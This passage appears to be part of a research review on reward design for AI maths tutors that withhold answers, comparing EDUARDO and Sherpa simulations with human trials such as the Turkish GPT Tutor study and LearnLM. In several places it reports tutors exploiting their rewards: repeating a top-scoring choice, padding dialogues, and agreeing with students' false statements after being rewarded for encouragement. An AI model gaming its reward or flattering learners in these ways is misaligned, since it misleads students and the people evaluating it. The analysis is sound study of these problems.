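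At 27B, leakage was 9% before and after training, while the gain on the new problem rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 5% of dialogues and produced a gain of 0.41 on the tutored problem, without training on this student. Like GPT-5.2's results, this suggests that much of the conflict in the λ sweep came from using a small tutor. The same settings raised the student's gain at every size, but the smaller EDUARDO tutors based on Qwen3.5 still leaked in 25% and 31% of dialogues.

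These are averages over all problems. If withholding mainly hurts students who are far from a solution, gains on easier problems could hide the harm. Breaking the results down by the student's starting solve rate would show whether this happened.

The 27B tutor also did well on single replies. MathTutorBench's reward model scored its reply above the human teacher's in 89% of MathDial cases, up from 82% before training. Scoring single replies is closer to the reward model's original task than ranking whole dialogues. On a second set of real maths conversations, the tutor's share of wins fell slightly, from 84% to 82%. The Gemini judge's rating for correctness and suitable language in whole dialogues also fell, from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5, even though the reward had a gate for correctness.

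### Gates and penalties in other work

With a weighted penalty, enough success can make up for a violation, but with a gate it can't. Results from outside tutoring suggest why this matters. *H²R* (2026) describes a model that learned to solve maths problems with an extra reward for intermediate progress. The model's accuracy was 45.7% when only correct solutions could earn the extra reward, 41.3% with a softer gate, and 39.1% with no gate. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong solutions had a high progress score.

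A penalty on giving information could make a tutor withhold it from the students who need it most. *Translate-R1* (2026) found a similar problem when it trained models to decide when a translation tool was worth using. Ordinary penalties for using the tool made the models avoid it almost everywhere. This raised their scores by a point or two in languages they already knew well, but on questions in low-resource languages they scored 49 and 50, compared with 75 when a gate controlled the penalty, and no penalty weight fixed this.

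According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), hard gates worked badly when the score they depended on was continuous instead of right or wrong. Models trained with various cut-offs gave answers that were too short, and multiplying the reward by a length factor worked better. EDUARDO mostly avoids this problem because its gates depend on yes-or-no verdicts and its length discount multiplies the gain.

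*Sherpa* uses gates differently, to stop messages before the student sees them. A checker blocks any tutor message containing a number or arithmetic expression equal to the final answer. In the bracket problem, it would block "x = 7" and "21/3" but let "3x = 21" through. A separate gate blocks messages that don't match the simulated student's preferred kind of help, such as a comparison of two methods. The student sends back a scripted complaint, and the tutor can try again.

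Training discourages blocked messages even though they carry no penalty. A blocked message gets a reward of 0, while messages at the same point in other dialogues get a reward equal to the improvement that followed them. If those dialogues all improved the student's result by 0.4, the blocked message's reward is 0.4 lower than the others.

Adding an explicit penalty on top of this made the tutor worse. With no penalty, the tutor scored 79.2% on MathTutorBench's teaching tasks, and its simulated students' accuracy after tutoring was 69.0%. A penalty of 0.25 for failing either gate lowered the teaching score to 70.6% but left student accuracy almost unchanged at 69.1%. A penalty of 0.5 lowered the teaching score to 66.0% and student accuracy to 57.5%. Because the penalty covered both gates, these results don't isolate the effect of penalizing disclosure.

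If a blocked message already earns less reward than the alternatives, an extra penalty may only push the tutor towards whatever passes the gates most reliably. But in EDUARDO, without the gates, telling the student the answer earned about as much as guiding them. Whether a penalty is needed seems to depend on whether telling already lowers the tutor's reward.

### TutorMoments with and without the rubric

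Macina and colleagues also tested the 27B tutor on 100 moments from TutorMoments, using both the plain prompt and the prompt that explained the trade-off.

| Tutor | Scaffolding (plain → explained) | Rigour (plain → explained) | Avoids too much help (plain → explained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
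| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO had the highest scores for scaffolding and for avoiding too much help, although its leads over Gemini 3.5 Flash were only 0.02 and 0.01. It also used fewer tokens of private reasoning (about 155 per message, compared with 369 to 970 for the others), partly because its reward discounted long reasoning. Training improved the 27B model on all three measures, but so did the longer prompt. With that prompt, the Claude and Gemini models scored well above EDUARDO on rigour.

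The absolute scores depend heavily on the set-up. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 with the plain prompt, it scored 0.62 for scaffolding, 0.21 for rigour and 0.46 for avoiding too much help. They used 520 moments, a different simulated student and a Claude judge, whereas Macina and colleagues used a Gemini judge. The difference in judges may explain part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues compared judges with teachers' notes, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 68% of the cases in which at least one teacher had noted too much help, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 36%. The judge in the EDUARDO test was a newer Gemini model, which may catch more of these cases.

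### Teaching moves gained and lost

The reward doesn't specify any teaching move, so changes in the tutor's habits give some idea of what the masked test favours. Macina and colleagues had a judge sort the 27B tutor's moves under the plain prompt into the 13 types defined for TutorMoments.

| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
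| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise and check-ins | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates probably account for most of the drop in how often the tutor explains and supplies answers, but they don't require it to ask for justification. In one example, Katie's sequence added 2 each time and Tom's doubled, and a student had to say which was arithmetic. The untrained model explained the difference itself and told the student to check option B. The trained tutor asked the student for the key difference, and the student explained that one sequence added and the other multiplied.

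That explanation then appears in the student's own messages, which the mask doesn't hide. Macina and colleagues explain the increase this way, and their account fits the reward well. But the tutor's instructions during training also said that students remember best what they choose, work out and put into their own words, and the tutor may have carried that advice over to conversations without those instructions. Comparing the moves of tutors trained with and without the mask, under the same instructions, would help separate the two influences.

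Guiding questions rose by even more than requests for justification, but this increase is less clearly an improvement, because Zhang and colleagues define the category to include leading questions that funnel a student towards an answer without asking for reasons. EDUARDO's leakage gate should reject the worst of these, but it's unclear from the count how many of the 41.4% left the important decisions to the student.

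After training, the tutor never stepped back to let the student work independently, a useful move it had made before. Stepping back might help the student with later problems, but the reward depends on a single test after a single problem. Before that test, another question may produce more notes for the student to use, while stepping back adds nothing to the reward. The tutor also sent more messages, 9.5 per dialogue compared with 7.0 before training, and ended only 53% of dialogues itself, compared with 82%. The length discount limits how long each message is but not how many the tutor sends. PEARL's dialogues similarly grew when extra rounds carried no penalty.

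Losing this move matters because reducing support over time is part of scaffolding. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, point out that support that never fades fosters dependence. They found a similar loss in a different kind of training. Their metric scored each choice in a plan of five learning activities as if the learner stayed the same throughout. A model fine-tuned on this metric learned to repeat the highest-scoring choice in every activity. Its score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on the cases they corrected, but its average rating from trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

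EDUARDO's reward covers a whole dialogue, so it doesn't have quite this flaw, but it also leaves out how a student changes across problems. A longer practice session could correct this. The tutor might help with one equation, watch the student try a second and earn reward for a third that the student solves alone. Holding back help on the second equation would give the tutor information about what the student still needs. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial that used reinforcement learning to choose the order of practice problems. Students who followed the adaptive order did better on an unassisted final exam than those with a fixed order. That system learned to choose problems, not to write a tutor's replies, but it shows that a reward can extend beyond one exercise.

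### One student model and one subject

The comparison of EDUARDO's parts used one training run per version, at one model size. *Sherpa* gives some idea of how much repeated runs can differ. Across three runs of its main method, the students' overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and for one type of student it was 5.6. Differences of 0.02 in EDUARDO's gain are therefore too small to interpret. Removing the gates changed leakage by 30 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

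All the EDUARDO tutors also trained with the same student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They may have learned what works on that model's particular mistakes, and TutorMoments can't rule this out because it scores the tutor and not what its student learns. *Sherpa* tests this risk more directly. A tutor trained with the reward of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues raised its training student's accuracy from 48.6% to 52.7%, averaged over seven types of student preference. With a Llama student, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 38.5%, and with a Gemma student it fell from 14.3% to 14.0%. The tutor raised the accuracy of a Llama student with no built-in preference from 43.1% to 50.0%, so some of its skill carried over.

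Training with several kinds of simulated student helped. A tutor trained on four preferences raised the Llama student's average to 53.5% and the Gemma student's to 21.7%. It improved results even for preferences that weren't in its training. Macina and colleagues likewise recommend training future tutors with more varied students.

All of this work is in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a model can produce a matching problem by changing the numbers. A near-transfer test for "Why does a cold glass get wet on the outside?" would need a new situation that depends on the same idea, such as a bathroom mirror after a shower, and a reliable way to judge the child's explanation. Even in mathematics, the test comes right after the dialogue, with the student's notes still in view, so it can't measure what a student would remember a week later.

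## What human students learn from tutors that tell or withhold

Researchers have to test human students to find out whether withholding answers leaves them better able to work alone, because a simulated student can't lose interest in a conversation or forget it by the following week. Several randomised trials provide relevant evidence, although most were designed to answer a different question.

### Better practice without a better exam

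*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with AI tutors at a large Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, with each class assigned to one of three conditions. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem was conceptually similar to a practice problem, so the exam tested near transfer.

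One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant built on GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The control group had only textbooks and notes. In the table, the score for each tutor group is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that tutor.

| Condition | Practice, with help (%) | Exam, without help (%) |
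|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who had used GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than the control group, or about 0.19 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had almost no effect on exam scores. The 95% confidence interval for that effect is about −0.11 to +0.08 standard deviations, so a large benefit is unlikely.

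The solve-rate gain in the λ sweep is more like the practice score than the exam score, because the simulated student answers the tutored problem while it can still see the conversation. By that measure, both tutors would look successful. GPT Tutor's result also shows that leakage is not the only problem, since a tutor can withhold the solution, help students solve far more problems and still leave them no better at solving similar ones alone.

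The tutors also differed in accuracy, so the trial doesn't show that withholding answers prevented the harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the prompts. GPT Tutor's prompt included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while GPT Base's had only the problem. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer ten times on each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time.

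Bastani and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by relating students' scores to GPT Base's error rate on each problem. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Students most often just asked it for the answer. The researchers conclude that students copied its answers without following the reasoning, and that this copying did more harm than the errors.

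Their regression also estimates effects for problems on which GPT Base made no errors. On these problems, GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points and GPT Tutor by 34. On the matching exam problems, GPT Base lowered scores by 3.5 points and GPT Tutor raised them by 2.9, but neither effect is clearly different from zero. About two-thirds of GPT Base's estimated harm remains when its answers are right. This supports the copying explanation, though less firmly than the overall result might suggest.

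Students had a reason to copy because their practice scores counted towards their grades. Those who used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A reward based on students' own ratings would have reflected both errors.

### Stepping in after a mistake

GPT Tutor waited for students to ask for help. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested a tutor that starts a conversation after every attempt and guides the student if the answer is wrong. The participants were 400 American adults, recruited online, who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem. They then practised on three harder problems, such as one about a rectangular yard with a gate, and had to attempt each one before getting any feedback.

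After the attempt, one group saw the correct equation. A second group also got a general explanation, and a third got that explanation plus an explanation of their own mistake. The fourth group talked to a Socratic tutor, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked questions about smaller parts of the problem. If the participant hadn't found the equation after six replies, the tutor stated and explained it.

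Everyone then took a test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, and another combined several skills.

| Feedback after each attempt | Practised skills (%) | Combined skills (%) | Minutes of practice | Frustration rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41 | 46 | 6.8 | 3.13 |
| General explanation | 48 | 41 | 6.8 | 3.23 |
| Explanation of own mistake | 42 | 36 | 7.3 | 3.05 |
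| Socratic tutor | 54 | 42 | 13.3 | 2.53 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations above the two explanation groups pooled (p = 0.048), although Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. They found no advantage for the Socratic group on the combined question or on another fencing problem like the one participants had failed at the start.

The evidence for the benefit is fairly weak. If the true difference were 0.24 standard deviations, a trial of this size would detect it only about half the time. The Socratic group also practised for nearly twice as long, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems. The test came straight after the session, so it doesn't measure what people remembered later.

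The Socratic tutor led participants to the right equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes. Participants who resolved more mistakes did better on the test, even after the researchers accounted for how many problems they had solved at the first attempt. Asher and colleagues suggest that turning a failure into a success helps people learn and keeps them motivated. But people who find a topic easier are also more likely to resolve their mistakes, so the correlation may partly reflect ability.

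The Socratic tutor would sometimes fail the strict leakage rule that Macina and colleagues used for EDUARDO, which forbids the tutor from stating the final answer before the student does, even after several failed attempts. A tutor trained with that rule would learn to avoid the last step of the Socratic tutor's design. The trial can't show whether that step helped, because everyone in the Socratic group had the same tutor.

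In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested students after a longer delay. They varied whether more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee had AI support while practising maths on a platform, and whether the students had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. Students with AI support attempted fewer questions but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. On a test one week later, combining AI support with the three-in-a-row requirement produced the most encouraging results, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to one of the practised exercises. Improvement on the next attempt is therefore weak evidence of what students will know a week later.

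### LearnLM with real pupils

Google's LearnLM barely helped the simulated student in the λ sweep, but it did much better with teenagers. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested it with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The pupils used Eedi, a maths platform that offers help when someone gets the first question on a topic wrong.

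The platform gave 91 pupils a pre-written hint about their mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the researchers randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM's instructions were to ask Socratic questions without revealing the answer. The supervisor could edit or replace each message before the pupil saw it.

| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try (%) | First question on the next topic (%) |
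|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| Supervised LearnLM | 93.0 | 66.2 |

On the next topic, LearnLM's pupils did 5.5 points better than those with human tutors. The 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so they may have done no better. Pupils with either kind of tutor beat those who got only a hint. The gap between human tutoring and hints was 26 points on the original question but under 5 on the next topic. We would expect the gap to narrow somewhat on a different topic, but the result again shows how much success on the tutored problem can exaggerate a tutor's effect.

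The supervisors probably account for some of LearnLM's success. They sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. About 44% of those changes, or roughly one in nine drafts, adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. Tutors described LearnLM asking pupils to explain further when they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Other pupils became so frustrated that they lost interest in the question.

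LearnLM might therefore have done worse without supervision. Still, the contrast with its result in the sweep is a good reason not to treat a small gain by one simulated student as proof that a tutor withholds too much.

### When students don't use the tutor

Supervised chats and paid experiments don't show whether students in ordinary schools will use a tutor. According to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), children in two high-poverty districts used an AI literacy tutor so little that researchers couldn't determine whether it worked.

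In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found a similar problem in a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but withholds answers. The researchers randomly chose grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. Other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching and practice software.

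Maths scores on the district's regular assessment rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The estimated effect of a full year's participation was 0.14. Earlier research on Khan Academy would predict gains of about this size without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have contributed little. Human tutoring typically produces gains of around 0.3.

Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A mathematical question or a step of reasoning appeared in 14.5% of messages, and most of the others were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reports that many students who interacted with Khanmigo sent off-topic messages or tried to persuade it to give them the answer.

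Khanmigo's low use can't be pinned on withholding, because every student who had it got the version that withheld answers. In the Turkish trial, students sent more messages to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base, and the number rose over the four sessions. But they were in a supervised classroom and couldn't open another chatbot, whereas Khanmigo's users could ignore it. Asher and colleagues' participants found the Socratic tutor less frustrating than explanations, but the tutor appeared automatically and the participants were being paid.

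A tutor that resolves a larger share of the mistakes students bring to it can still resolve fewer mistakes overall if students use it less. Suppose a strict tutor resolves 80% of the mistakes students bring to it, while a more generous one resolves 50%. If students bring 17% of their mistakes to the strict tutor and 40% to the generous one, the strict tutor resolves about 14% of all mistakes and the generous one 20%. The 17% comes from Khanmigo, and the other figures are invented. In a training loop, the simulated student takes part in every dialogue, so the strict tutor would always look better.

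### When telling helps

These trials give little support to the idea that any disclosure is a fault. Even GPT Tutor's instructions let it explain a mistake and, if necessary, reveal the next step once students had shown their work and said where they were stuck. For a problem about parallel lines, teachers told it to ask students who had made no progress what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. A judge using the 2026 rule might reject that question because it names the key idea before the student has attempted the problem.

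Telling students the answer after a failed attempt may work better than telling them at the start. Asher and colleagues argue that an attempt shows students what they don't know, so they can look for that information in the feedback. Their participants scored 15% on a fencing problem before practice and 64% on a similar one afterwards, with little difference between the four groups. Just seeing the correct equation after each attempt may therefore have taught them something.

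However, every participant had failed the first problem, so some would probably have improved on a second try anyway. The trial also lacked a group that received no feedback and a group that received the answers before trying. It is therefore stronger evidence that students can still learn when told the answer after an attempt than that the attempt made telling effective.

Novices in Asher and colleagues' study who got explanations did not reliably learn more than those who saw only the correct equation. Yet the assistance dilemma suggests that novices need more information than other students, and research on cognitive load suggests why, since a problem with too many unfamiliar parts can overwhelm working memory. The researchers suggest that novices may struggle to follow an explanation, and that breaking the problem into smaller questions may help them more. They also note that earlier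 studies usually found detailed feedback better than the correct answer alone.

Neither Asher and colleagues nor Bastani and colleagues found clear evidence that weaker students benefit less from a tutor that withholds. We would expect such a difference if withholding mainly harmed weaker students. In the fencing trial, the effect of the Socratic tutor on test scores didn't vary reliably with participants' initial scores. In Turkey, the researchers found little support for differences between the student groups they had planned to compare.

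These results don't rule out harm to students who are missing prerequisites. The fencing trial excluded anyone who could already solve the first problem, which left a fairly narrow range of ability. Both tutors also gave more help when students struggled. Asher and colleagues predict that students who can't answer even the smaller questions will first need to be taught the prerequisites, but they haven't tested this.

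### What simulated students leave out

Scarlatos and colleagues compared real and simulated students using chats between middle-school pupils and human tutors on Eedi, the platform used in the LearnLM trial. Models instructed to act as students rarely made the same mistakes as real pupils, answered correctly too often, and went off topic too rarely. Real pupils wrote 4.1 words per message on average, compared with 10.9 for a model that had seen an example dialogue.

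In the masked test, the simulated student can reread only its own messages, so message length affects the result. A talkative model will have written useful notes, while a pupil who replies "yes" will have almost nothing to reread but may still have understood. The same tutor question could therefore earn very different rewards with the two students, even if both had learned the same amount.

Training the simulated student on real dialogues makes it more realistic in some ways. After such training, Llama-3.1-8B, which plays the student in the main maths experiments, gave the same kind of reply as the real pupil 67% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1 with instructions alone. Matching mistakes was much harder, and the trained models made the same mistake as the real pupil in only 5% to 8% of cases. GPT-4.1 reached 19% when given a summary of that pupil's behaviour in the dialogue,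 but a training loop for new students wouldn't have that summary.

The highest achievable score is unknown, because a pupil might reply differently if asked the same question twice. Scarlatos and colleagues also compared only single replies. They didn't test whether real and simulated students learn equally from the same help, which is the most important comparison for training tutors. A simulated student could sound exactly like a 13-year-old but learn more from a vague hint than a real 13-year-old would.

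Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, used a simulated student whose progress depended on the number of exchanges and not on the quality of the teaching. If the student knew the prerequisites, the probability of a good response after $n$ interactions on a subtopic was

$$P = \min\left(\frac{n}{k}, 1\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of interactions that the student needs. With $k = 4$, the probability after two interactions is 50%, whether the tutor has given two excellent hints or asked two empty questions. This simplification is reasonable for the study's main purpose, which was to train a system to choose the next topic. It makes the simulation unsuitable for deciding how much a tutor should disclose.

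In a smaller experiment, Tio and colleagues trained the tutor's replies with GRPO, using a judge model that awarded one point for each of five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The tutor began opening almost every message with the same kind of praise, and the researchers considered the tutor too artificial to use. A teenager might quit a session with such a tutor, even though a simulated student would keep answering.

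A further concern is that rewarding encouragement makes tutors agree with false statements. A judge found 40 cases of this in about 148,000 words from the trained tutor and one case in 679 words from the untrained model. The untrained sample is too small to show whether training made the problem worse.

### No trial isolates a leakage penalty

None of these trials compares versions of one tutor trained with and without a leakage penalty. GPT Tutor and the Socratic tutor from Asher and colleagues withheld answers because they were prompted to. The trials also don't isolate the effect of withholding answers in general, because the conditions they compared differed in other ways.

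| Comparison | Other differences |
|---|---|
| GPT Tutor and GPT Base | Accuracy, and teachers' notes on common mistakes |
| Socratic tutor and explanations | Further attempts, conversation and twice the practice time |
| Supervised LearnLM and human tutors | Who drafted the messages |
| Khanmigo and usual remedial lessons | Practice software, teaching and amount of practice |

Other trials show that AI help can work, but they varied the source of the help instead of how much it disclosed, so they don't answer this question either. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to maths help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although the two kinds of help didn't differ significantly.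 *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers some tools that coached students without revealing final answers and others that gave worked answers on request. But instructors designed the tools for their own courses, so a comparison between the two kinds would also reflect differences between subjects, students and teachers.

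In a direct test, researchers would train two tutors from the same model, changing only the penalty weight. Both tutors would have the same prompt and access to the correct solutions. The researchers would randomly assign students to one of the tutors, require an attempt before any help, and test them on new problems a week later. They would also record how often students used the tutor, since a stricter version might teach well but drive students away.

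The exam gap between GPT Tutor and GPT Base was 5 points, or about 0.18 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, a trial would need roughly 480 students per tutor, or more if it assigned tutors to whole classes. It would need about four times as many students to test whether the penalty mainly hurts those who start far behind, assuming that half the students are in that group and that the penalty's effect on them differs from its effect on the others by 0.18 standard deviations.
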